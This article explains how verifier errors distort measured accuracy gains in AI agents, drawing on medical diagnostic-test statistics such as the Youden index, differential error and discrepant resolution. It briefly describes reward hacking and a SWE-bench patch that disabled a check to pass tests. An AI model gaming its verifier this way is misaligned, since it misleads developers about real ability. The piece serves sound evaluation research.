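# Measuring accuracy gains in AI agents when the verifier makes mistakes

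## How a fallible verifier distorts a measured gain

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a fault in a program or handling a customer's refund. Agents can make thousands of attempts in a day, far more than people could mark, so developers use a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each attempt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such checkers and group the checkers by how they work. An answer matcher compares the agent's final answer with an answer key. A test suite runs the agent's code against a list of required behaviours. A judge is a second language model that reads the work and gives a verdict.

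Developers also use verifiers to train agents. In reinforcement learning from a verifier's verdicts, the model makes several attempts at the same task, the verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Repeating this over many tasks produces a verifier-trained agent. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to label anything. But the algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and as Gupta and Joshi note, that includes wrong work. After training, the developers want to know how much the agent has improved, and often the only way they can measure this is with the same verifier or a closely related one.

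Software tests can accept an incorrect repair. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from public Python projects, and it counts an agent's repair (a "patch") as correct if it passes certain tests. In one issue, a mathematics library failed to create a point in the plane under one setting because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch turned off the check under that setting. The patch passed the tests, although the library would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) describe this case in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* and found that 7.8% of the passing patches they studied failed when they ran all of the developers' tests.

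Tests on the same benchmark can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Answer matchers can also reject correct answers. For example, a matcher that compares characters will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2".

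Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. To assess a new diagnostic test, they compare its results with a reference standard, which the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. A gold standard is a reference that makes no errors, but White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) write in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* that the reference standard is "rarely perfectly accurate". Treating an imperfect reference as perfect biases the estimate of the new test's accuracy, and a good deal of medical statistics addresses how to handle this bias.

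### Two analogies with medicine

People who borrow from those statistics draw one of two analogies, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

In the prevalence analogy, the verifier is the diagnostic test, the agent's attempts are the patients, being correct is having the disease, and the agent's true success rate is the prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women and girls in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. This suggests that more than half of the apparent prevalence came from the test's mistakes, though the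 false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

In the new-test analogy, the agent is the new test and the verifier, or the answer key inside it, is the old reference. Each question has a true answer independent of both, and either can get it wrong. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous lesions. When biopsy was treated as infallible, the cell test appeared to find 65% of the lesions. But biopsy finds only about 74% of them and wrongly reports lesions in 9% of people without any. Correcting for those errors, on the assumption that the two tests err independently, raised the cell test's figure to 89%, so its original low score was largely due to biopsy's errors.

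An agent that has become more accurate than its answer key is in the same position as a new diagnostic test that is more accurate than its reference standard. The FDA guidance warns that when two tests disagree, the new one is not necessarily wrong. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, observe that claims to have beaten a gold standard are hard to assess because there is no perfect standard to check them against.

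Suppose the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong on one question in ten. An agent that answers every question correctly scores 90%. An agent that has learned to reproduce the key, including its mistakes, scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time. Replacing the first agent with the second would lower true accuracy by ten points but raise measured accuracy by ten. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the agent and the key err on the same questions. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* makes the same point about scans and the references used to judge them.

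The word "sensitivity" also means different things in the two analogies. It describes the verifier in the prevalence analogy and the agent in the new-test analogy, where a study sets out to estimate it. From here on, sensitivity and specificity always describe the verifier.

### From error rates to a score

Write θ for the true success rate, the share of the agent's attempts that are in fact correct, and p for the apparent success rate, the share that the verifier accepts. Two probabilities describe the verifier:

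- Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it accepts correct work.
- Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it rejects incorrect work. One minus specificity is the false acceptance rate.

Suppose that before training an agent makes 1,000 attempts with θ = 0.40, and that the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.20. Of the 400 correct attempts it accepts 360. Of the 600 incorrect ones it accepts 120. The apparent success rate is therefore 480 in 1,000, or 0.48, and a quarter of the accepted work is wrong. In general, accepted work is either correct work that the verifier recognised or incorrect work that it missed, so

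p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where J = Se + Sp − 1.

J is the Youden index. The graph of the apparent success rate against the true rate θ is a straight line with slope J and an intercept equal to the false acceptance rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and its line passes through the origin. When J = 0, the line is flat because the verifier accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, so θ can't be estimated from its verdicts, however many there are. In the running example, J is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also identifies J as the quantity that determines whether training with a noisy verifier improves the model, has no effect or makes it worse.

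The raw score overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones, because the line starts above zero and climbs too slowly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the switch occurs where the true success rate equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which puts the switch at 0.75. In the running example it is at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or about 0.67. The untrained agent's true success rate of 0.40 is well below that point, so its raw score of 0.48 is too high, by eight percentage points.

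### From a score to a gain

One might hope that these errors cancel when the same verifier scores the agent before and after training. They cancel only in part. Write the formula for p once for the old agent and once for the new, allow the verifier's error rates to differ between them, and subtract. With Δ for "new minus old" and FA for the false acceptance rate, the result is

Δp = J(old)·Δθ + ΔSe·θ(new) + ΔFA·(1 − θ(new)).

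The first term is the true gain multiplied by the old agent's Youden index. The remaining term, the differential term, does not depend on the size of the true gain. It arises only because the verifier treats the new agent's work differently from the old agent's. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, states this identity for successive versions of an agent and traces the algebra to epidemiological papers by Bross in 1954 and by Copeland and colleagues in 1977.

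Two versions of the running example show each term separately. In Case A, training raises θ from 0.40 to 0.55 and the verifier's error rates don't change. In Case B, training leaves θ at 0.40, but the new agent's wrong answers are more convincing, so the false acceptance rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

| | θ | Sensitivity | False acceptance | p | True gain (points) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
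| Before training | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.480 | – | – |
| Case A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.585 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Case B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.540 | 0 | 6 |

In Case A, verifier error only shrinks the measured gain, from 15 points to 0.70 × 15 = 10.5 points. The relative gain shrinks more, from 37.5% to about 22%. In Case B, the agent solves no more tasks than before, and the whole apparent gain of 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 comes from differential verifier error.

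*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reaches the same result another way. Each score has a signed error, which is false acceptances minus false rejections as a share of all attempts, and the error in a comparison is the difference between the two signed errors. Before training, the signed error is 12 − 4 = +8 points. In Case A it falls to 9 − 5.5 = +3.5 points, because there are fewer wrong attempts to accept and more right ones to reject. The measured gain is therefore 4.5 points smaller than the true gain. Even when a verifier's error rates stay fixed, its signed error changes with the agent's accuracy, so subtracting one score from the other does not remove the error.

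### Differential and non-differential error

Medical research, which usually compares two arms of a trial, has long distinguished between the two cases. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) defines error as non-differential if sensitivity and specificity are each the same in both arms, and as differential if either differs. The same definitions apply to agents, with the old and new agents in place of the two arms.

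Non-differential error is the milder of the two kinds. As long as J is above zero, the apparent gain has the right sign and is never larger than the true gain. Cappelleri and Chambers show the size of the effect in a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire score to classify men as having normal function or not. On the raw scores, 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group counted as normal, a difference of 34 points. The questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88, so J was 0.85. Dividing the 34-point difference by J gives a corrected difference of about 40 points. The ratio between the arms changes far more, from 3.5 to nearly 19, because most of the apparent successes on placebo were false positives.

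That calculation assumes that the questionnaire misclassified both arms alike. The assumption is reasonable there because the trial was double-blind, so a man who did not know which pill he took had little reason to fill in the form differently. Verifier-trained agents have no equivalent of blinding. Training selects behaviour that the verifier accepts, and the same verifier may later score the agent. "Reward hacking", in which an agent learns to win acceptance without doing the task, would be an especially serious form of differential error.

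Differential error can bias a comparison in either direction. The measured gain of 10.5 points in Case A would disappear if sensitivity fell from 0.90 to about 0.71 for the trained agent, as might happen if it found correct solutions in forms that the verifier does not recognise. Any further fall would make a real improvement look like a decline. The effect of a change in error rates depends on the new agent's true accuracy, θ, because the identity multiplies a change in false acceptance by the agent's failure rate and a change in sensitivity by its success rate. With θ at 0.40, a ten-point rise in false acceptance adds six points to the score. With θ at 0.90, it adds one point, while a ten-point fall in sensitivity removes nine, so wrongful rejection is the greater concern for a strong agent.

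The verifier's average error rates can also differ between two agents even when its error rates on each task are the same for both. Li distinguishes these two kinds of equality and notes that neither implies the other. Suppose the verifier's sensitivity is 0.95 on tasks that are easy to check and 0.70 on tasks that are hard to check. If 80% of the old agent's successes are on easy-to-check tasks, the verifier's average sensitivity for that agent is 0.90. If the new agent has learned to solve more of the hard-to-check tasks, so that only 60% of its successes are on easy-to-check ones, the average drops to 0.85. The verifier then misses a larger share of the new agent's successes, which lowers its measured accuracy even though neither agent has fooled the verifier.

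A verifier with high overall accuracy can still distort a measured gain, as an experiment by Crayton illustrates. The experiment compared prompts rather than agents, but the arithmetic is the same. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In one audit the scorer achieved an F1 of 0.916 (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1). The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. When a separate language model regraded the same 300 pairs of replies, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. A second regrader also found a difference of 2.3 points. Both regraders were language models with unmeasured errors of their own, so 2.3 points cannot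 be taken as the true difference, but their estimate was only about a quarter of the scorer's.

### Five views on what to do

A developer who runs the verifier before and after training gets two numbers, the old p and the new p, but these depend on six unknowns: the true success rate, sensitivity and specificity for each agent. An apparent gain of six points is therefore consistent with a true gain of 8.6 points if the error rates held steady, with no gain at all (Case B), or with a true loss of five points if the false acceptance rate rose from 0.20 to just under 0.35. More attempts would only make the two numbers more precise. To work out the true gain, the developer also needs an assumption or a closer check of some of the work.

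Medical statisticians have tried most of the ways to handle a fallible verifier, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) collects them from 209 articles on tests that lack a full gold standard. For agents, there are five main approaches to compare. The first reports the verifier's score unchanged, on the ground that constant error rates leave the sign of the gain right and, if anything, understate its size. The second, discrepant resolution, rechecks only the cases where agent and verifier disagree, since those are where the verifier could have wrongly failed the agent. The third measures the verifier's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration sample that a better standard has also graded, then solves the formula for θ. The fourth, used when no single standard is trustworthy enough, runs several imperfect verifiers and either infers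 the truth from their pattern of agreement or combines them by a fixed rule. The fifth uses the better standard to regrade a random sample of both agents' work and estimates the gain from that sample.

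## Reporting the verifier's score as it stands

The simplest approach is to publish the share of attempts that the verifier accepted before and after training, without correcting for the verifier's errors. If its error rates are the same before and after training and J is above zero, these errors can only shrink the measured gain. A developer who sees the score rise from 48% to 58.5% could then conclude that the agent has improved by at least 10.5 points, sampling error aside, without knowing anything else about the verifier.

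Correcting the score would not make that conclusion firmer. Dividing the apparent gain by J scales the gain and its standard error equally, so their ratio, which determines statistical significance, stays the same. This assumes the developer knows J exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from a sample of graded work, and the error in that estimate makes the corrected gain less certain.

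Raw scores are also easy to reproduce. The same rule applies to every agent, and anyone who runs the same answer matcher on the same answers gets the same result, which is not true of a panel of experts. Acceptance by the verifier is sometimes the right target. For example, a team whose release process runs a particular test suite wants patches that pass it. Training can also work with an imperfect verifier, since random errors mostly slow learning, according to Gupta and Joshi.

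### What the shrinkage costs

A smaller gain is harder to tell from chance. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain in Case A at the usual 5% significance level, and gives each agent a separate set of tasks. The number of attempts needed per agent is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured success rates before and after training, and 7.85 is the constant for that power and significance level. A perfect verifier would measure 0.40 and 0.55, so n would be about 170. The verifier in Case A measures 0.48 and 0.585, which raises n to about 350.

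The number of attempts needed grows roughly as 1/J², because the measured gain is J times the true gain and the formula divides by the square of the measured gain. A J of 0.70 roughly doubles the number of attempts and a J of 0.50 quadruples it. Running 180 more attempts per agent may well cost less than paying an expert to grade a few dozen. But a fixed benchmark may not have enough tasks. With a J of 0.50, the developer would need about 680 per agent, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Running both agents on the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, but a low J still means more attempts.

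The 1/J² rule underestimates the required sample when successes are rare. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example from research that links medical records. An event happens to 10% of people exposed to some risk and to 5% of the others, and the records capture events with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The measured ratio is 1.46 instead of 2. The difference shrinks only from 5 points to 4.25, but false positives add so much noise that the required sample doubles, from about 430 to 870 per group, where 1/J² would predict about 600. Similarly, if a verifier with these error rates scores an agent that improves from solving 5% of very hard tasks to solving 10%, the agent's score rises by less than half even though its success rate has doubled.

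Ratios are much less biased if the verifier never accepts wrong work. The apparent success rate is then sensitivity times θ, and sensitivity cancels when one rate is divided by the other. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, imperfect sensitivity alone, equal in both groups, left the estimated effect within about 3% of the truth. Lowering specificity from 1.00 to 0.99 biased the estimate noticeably towards no effect, because infections were rare.

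### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

A stricter version of this view keeps the raw numbers but restricts what people may call them. The US Food and Drug Administration takes this position on diagnostic tests in guidance that is not legally binding. When a company compares a new test with something other than a reference standard, the FDA recommends that it report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity. Positive agreement is the share of the comparator's positives that are also positive on the new test, and negative agreement is the equivalent for negatives. The company calculates these figures the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but it no longer claims that its test is right. The FDA also recommends publishing the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparator and confidence intervals.

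The FDA's worked example shows why agreement and accuracy need different names. Of 220 people, the comparator called 44 positive and the new test agreed on 40 of them, so positive agreement was 90.9%. Negative agreement was 171 out of 176, or 97.2%. But 51 people really had the condition, and the new test found 44 of them, or 86.3%. It correctly cleared 168 of the other 169, or 99.4%. Positive agreement therefore overstated how well the test detected the condition, while negative agreement understated how well it ruled the condition out. In seven cases, the two tests agreed and were both wrong. Agreement also depends on who is in the study. With four times as many healthy people, positive agreement would fall to 76.8% even though neither test had changed.

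The FDA's 2003 draft used a simpler main measure, overall agreement, which is the share of all cases on which the two tests match. The final 2007 version discourages using that figure alone. It gives an example of two tests that each agree with the comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, although their positive agreement is 67.8% and 97.6%. The draft also allowed claims of accuracy only for comparisons with true clinical status or a "perfect standard", one with a negligible risk of error. The final version requires only the best available method, as judged by professional opinion and practice. Under this considerably looser rule, a benchmark's full test suite might qualify as a reference standard despite known faults.

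If the test suite did not qualify as a reference standard, a report on Case A with 1,000 attempts per agent might read: "The test suite accepted 480 of 1,000 attempts before training and 585 of 1,000 after, a difference of 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.8). The suite is not a reference standard, and these figures do not measure correctness." Each agent has only one agreement figure here because every submitted patch is a claim of success. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions would have two, as would a judge compared with a test suite.

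The final guidance rules out four practices, and each has a counterpart for agents:

- Calling agreement "sensitivity" or "specificity". The AI report could not say "accuracy" or "tasks solved".
- Dropping unclear results, a point that the draft did not list. The developer could instead give two scores, one that counts crashes and timeouts of the verifier as acceptances and one that counts them as rejections.
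- Using results revised by discrepant resolution. The developer could not recheck only the disputed attempts and then publish an amended score.
- Using a comparator that depends on the new test's own result. This would exclude an answer key that someone revised in the light of the agent's answers.

A report that follows these rules is honest, but it may not contain what the reader wants to know. In Case B, it would correctly state that acceptance rose by six points, even though the agent had not improved. The FDA acknowledges a similar limit for medical tests. When a new test and its comparator agree poorly, statistical methods cannot identify which one is wrong from the comparison alone.

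### False rejections and the ceiling

When every attempt is correct, the apparent success rate equals the verifier's sensitivity. If the verifier accepts 94% of correct answers, a perfect agent that makes no effort to suit the verifier scores 94%. If the rejections were random, gains near the top would shrink by only 6%. But answer matchers tend to reject particular kinds of answer. If the matcher can't recognise the answers to 6% of questions in the form an agent would naturally write, an agent that has mastered all the other questions can learn to solve these, raising its true success rate by six points, without changing its apparent rate. If it then learns to write those answers in the accepted form, its apparent rate rises by six points even though it solves no more questions than before.

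The 94% figure comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which reported that one evaluation program accepted only about that share of its own reference answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined how often other checkers wrongly reject reference answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, mostly from mathematics datasets, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection must therefore be a mistake, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand. Xin tested four checkers: a program that tidies up and compares strings, a cascade that tries exact, numerical and then symbolic comparison, and two configurations of the Math-Verify library, one that reads the typesetting language LaTeX and one that reads plain expressions. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant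 to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the answers, so a score means little unless the report also names the configuration. The cascade never rejected a correct answer, and all of its failures were crashes or timeouts. The FDA advises against dropping such cases, and doing so here would raise the cascade's figure from 87.3% to 100%. The cascade also accepted some wrong answers in a pattern that an average would hide. Because it allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one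 when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

Xin's percentages describe artificial rewrites, and real agents do not produce these variants in equal numbers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three rule-based checkers on real answers from a strong open model. They treated the verdicts of the language model GPT-4o as the truth, after finding that it agreed closely with two human graders. Sensitivity ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across checkers and sets of mathematics questions, and from 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. At least 99% of the mathematics answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but specificity could still be lower than that. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the result is compatible with a false acceptance rate of about 8%.

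Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-examine 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. They had generated about a million answers in total, so if the checker accepted most of the rest, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a similar rate for a rule-based checker, which rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a standard set of 500 problems and accepted no wrong ones. Most of the wrongful rejections in *TinyV* were caused by differences in language, formatting and notation.

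### One rule, unequal treatment

A ceiling matters more when it is lower for some models than for others, because it can then change their ranking. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes such a case. The company's public ranking of open models included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and its checker expected each answer inside a fixed sentence that ended "I hope it is correct", which many models did not write. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with a better checker, the average score rose by 4.66 points, but some models gained far more than others. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because DeepSeek models put their answers in a typeset box that the old checker could not read. Some models climbed 200 places or more.

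The old checker had accepted little more than a third as many of the DeepSeek models' answers as the new one did. Training such a model only to write the expected sentence would have nearly tripled its score. People read the old scores as a measure of mathematical ability, which they were not, though one can argue that the scores were fair because following the required format is part of the task.

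Sensitivity can also fall as agents improve. Huang and colleagues found that checkers recognised a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, about 92% on average for the models trained to reason at length. They attribute this to difficult questions that only the stronger models solve, and whose answers are harder to match. When accuracy is already high, a small drop in sensitivity can hide almost all of a further gain. If an agent improves from 90% to 93% correct while the verifier's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers, the score rises only from 85.5% to 85.6%.

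The verifier's error rates can therefore differ between agents in either direction, but the case for the raw score assumes they are equal. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, which deals with studies of medical databases, recommends that researchers justify this assumption. To justify it for agents, a developer would have to grade some of both agents' work by a better standard, and could then estimate the gain directly.

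## Rechecking only the cases where agent and verifier disagree

Grading by a better standard is expensive, so developers tend to reserve it for attempts that the agent submitted as correct and the verifier rejected. Either the agent or the verifier must be wrong about each of these attempts, whereas rechecking cases where they agree seems a waste of money.

Microbiologists have used this method, called discrepant resolution, since at least 1984. Medical statisticians began arguing about it in the late 1990s, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to AI agents.

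### The infections that culture missed

The usual reference standard for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was cell culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacterium from a specimen. A positive culture is almost always right, but culture misses some infections. Newer tests that detect the bacterium's DNA found many of these infections, but each counted as a false alarm because culture had missed it.

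Researchers responded by running the new test and culture on every specimen, then running a third test, the resolver, wherever the first two disagreed. They took the resolver's result as the truth for those specimens. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, list studies that used this method for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections. Their example uses data that Wu and colleagues published in 1991 on 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects proteins from the bacterium, and the resolver was PCR, a DNA test.

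| Immunoassay | Culture | Specimens | Of these, positive on PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 20 | – |
| Positive | Negative | 7 | 4 |
| Negative | Positive | 3 | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 294 | 2 |

Because sensitivity and specificity describe the verifier here, this section uses "detection rate" for the share of infections the new test finds and "clearance rate" for the share of uninfected specimens it clears.

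With culture as the reference, the immunoassay detected 20 of 23 infections (0.870) and was negative for 294 of 301 uninfected specimens (0.977). PCR then detected infection in four of the seven specimens that were positive only by immunoassay, and found no infection in one of the three that were positive only by culture. With these corrections, the immunoassay had detected 24 of 26 infections (0.923) and was negative for 295 of 298 uninfected specimens (0.990).

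Discrepant resolution retests only the specimens on which the two tests disagree, but Wu and colleagues had also run PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe therefore recalculated the figures, counting a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR was positive. By that definition, the immunoassay found 24 of 29 infections, or 0.828, which is lower than its original score against culture. Its clearance rate stayed at 0.990.

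About two-thirds of the drop from 0.923 to 0.828 comes from the two infections that both tests had missed. The rest comes from the specimen that was positive on culture but negative on PCR, which still counts as infected under the either-test rule. With only 29 infections, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.65 to 0.92, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how good the immunoassay was. However, the direction in which resolution moved the figures was not due to chance.

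### Why resolution can only raise the figures

Let a be the number of specimens positive on both tests, b the number positive only on the new test, c the number positive only on culture, and d the number negative on both. The detection rate against culture is a/(a + c) and the clearance rate is d/(d + b). Suppose the resolver sides with the new test on x of the b specimens and on y of the c specimens. The figures become

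detection = (a + x)/(a + x + c − y) and clearance = (d + y)/(d + y + b − x).

Neither x nor y can be negative, so neither figure can fall. The resolver rechecks only specimens on which the two tests disagree, so it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse.

Rechecking only the disputed cases raises the figures even if the resolver decides at random. If Wu and colleagues had tossed a coin for each of the ten disputed specimens, they would on average have moved 3.5 of the seven and 1.5 of the three. The detection rate would have been about 0.94, higher than with PCR, and the clearance rate about 0.99. A rise after resolution is therefore not evidence that the old reference understated the new test's accuracy.

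The coin-toss result depends only on the ten disputed specimens, but most of the uncertainty about detection comes from the 294 that nobody would have retested. Alonzo and Pepe varied the number of infections among those 294. The detection rate under their either-test rule would be 0.889 if none were infected and 0.667 if nine were, about 3% of the group. The clearance rate hardly depends on this number and would still be 0.98 if half were infected.

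A perfect resolver doesn't remove the bias either. It corrects all of culture's errors among the disputed specimens, so the only errors left are those that culture shares with the new test. Infected people who tested negative on both and healthy people who tested positive on both are all counted as successes for the new test.

### When resolution is the lesser bias

Hadgu (1996) raised this objection in the *Lancet*, in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, and pointed out that the upward bias remains even when the resolver is perfect. Alonzo and Pepe report that Hadgu (1997), Miller (1998), and Lipman and Astles (1998) worked out the size of the bias with algebra and numerical examples. Alonzo and Pepe also object on principle that a standard should be independent of the test it judges, whereas under discrepant resolution a specimen's final status depends partly on the new test's result.

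Defenders reply that culture alone may be further from the truth. The bias from an imperfect reference can be very large. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that finds 98% of infections but appears to find only 67% when judged against such a reference. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the two biases under conditions typical of DNA tests for chlamydia. They studied the common version of resolution, in which researchers recheck only the new test's apparent false alarms. For the clearance rate, resolution left a small bias, generally smaller than culture's. For the detection rate, the comparison depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

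A constructed example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, culture has a sensitivity of 0.80, and the new test has a true detection rate of 0.90 and a true clearance rate of 0.98. Suppose also that the two tests err independently and the resolver is perfect. The table shows the detection rate each method would give.

| Culture's specificity | Culture alone | Rechecking apparent false alarms | Rechecking all disagreements |
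|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 0.99 | 0.811 | 0.843 | 0.919 |

If culture never gives a false positive, culture alone gives the exact share of infections that the new test catches, while rechecking every disagreement gives a figure about two points too high. If culture wrongly reports an infection in 1% of healthy people, or nine people, the new test correctly clears almost all of them. Culture alone counts each of these correct clearances as a missed infection, so its figure is nine points too low. Rechecking is then clearly better, though still two points too high. In both rows, culture alone puts the clearance rate at about 0.96, while rechecking gives almost exactly the true 0.98.

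Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the resolved figures are always at least as high as the raw ones, but that neither set is guaranteed to be closer to the truth. Critics correctly said that the method is biased by design, but researchers using culture alone were also reporting biased figures, as the method's defenders pointed out. A researcher would need to know culture's error rates to tell which bias is smaller, and could then correct for those errors directly.

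The example assumes a perfect resolver, but real resolvers are often similar to the new test. A resolver that always gave the same result as the new test would settle every disagreement in the new test's favour, making its estimated detection and clearance rates 100%. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about the resolver and the new test making similar errors, for instance when one DNA test is used to resolve disagreements about another.

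A review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that methodologists typically advise against discrepant resolution and the FDA warns companies about it, but laboratories still use it. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, the new test and the reference disagreed on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers retested 52 of these with a third PCR, which agreed with the new test in 34 cases. They ran this PCR on the same DNA preparation, so too little DNA in the preparation could have caused errors in both tests. Researchers took more care in *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of chlamydia in Fiji. They extracted fresh DNA from both original samples and hid the first results from the people running the resolver. But they did no further testing where the first two tests agreed, so they could not have found errors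 that both tests shared.

### Composite reference standards

Alonzo and Pepe propose a composite reference standard instead. Researchers choose a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests other than the new one, and apply it whatever the new test's result. The either-test rule that gave 0.828 is one example. It saves some work because a culture-positive specimen needs no PCR, but the laboratory still has to run PCR on the many specimens that are negative on both culture and the new test, or at least on a sample of them.

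A composite avoids circularity but can still be wrong. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) analysed the rule that a person counts as infected if any test is positive. Each additional test catches more infections but also adds false positives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected and each test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, with independent errors. A single test would call 59 people infected, 19 of them wrongly, so a flawless new test would appear to find only 68% of infections. A composite of three tests would miss almost no infections but would wrongly call 56 healthy people infected, and the flawless test's apparent detection rate would fall to 47%.

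Schiller and colleagues conclude that such a composite is certain to be better than a single test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. If the composite and the new test tend to be wrong about the same people, the new test can look more accurate than it is.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* nevertheless recommends a composite for typhoid. In its constructed example, the composite gives steadier estimates than a single test, but much less accurate ones. The new test in the example finds 80% of infections. It scores 80% against test A, which has perfect specificity, but only 52.5% against a composite of A and a second test. If the new test and A tend to miss the same infections, it scores 96% against A alone and 53.2% against the composite.

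Requiring more than one positive result reduces false positives but doesn't solve the problem. Later evaluations of DNA tests for chlamydia classified a person as infected if at least two of four comparison tests were positive. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) simulated this rule. In one series of scenarios, none of the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate contained the true value, and the estimates changed with the number of people infected. By then, FDA-approved package inserts contained figures based on the rule.

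Developers who combine test suites usually count a patch as correct only if it passes every suite, which is the opposite of the either-test rule. This makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. If each of three suites accepts 95% of correct patches and their errors are independent, the combination accepts only 86% of them.

### Rechecking an agent's rejected work

An agent that submits a patch is claiming success, so agent and verifier disagree exactly when the verifier rejects the patch. In the running example, the verifier rejects 520 of 1,000 attempts before training, and 40 of these are correct. A perfect resolver would mark those 40 as correct and raise the score from 0.48 to 0.52. The true success rate is 0.40, so regrading more than half the attempts without error would make the estimate worse.

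Rechecking the rejections corrects the verifier's 40 wrongful rejections but leaves its 120 wrongful acceptances. The rechecked score is θ + (1 − θ)·FA, where θ is the true success rate and FA is the false acceptance rate. If the resolver is perfect, this score is an upper bound on θ.

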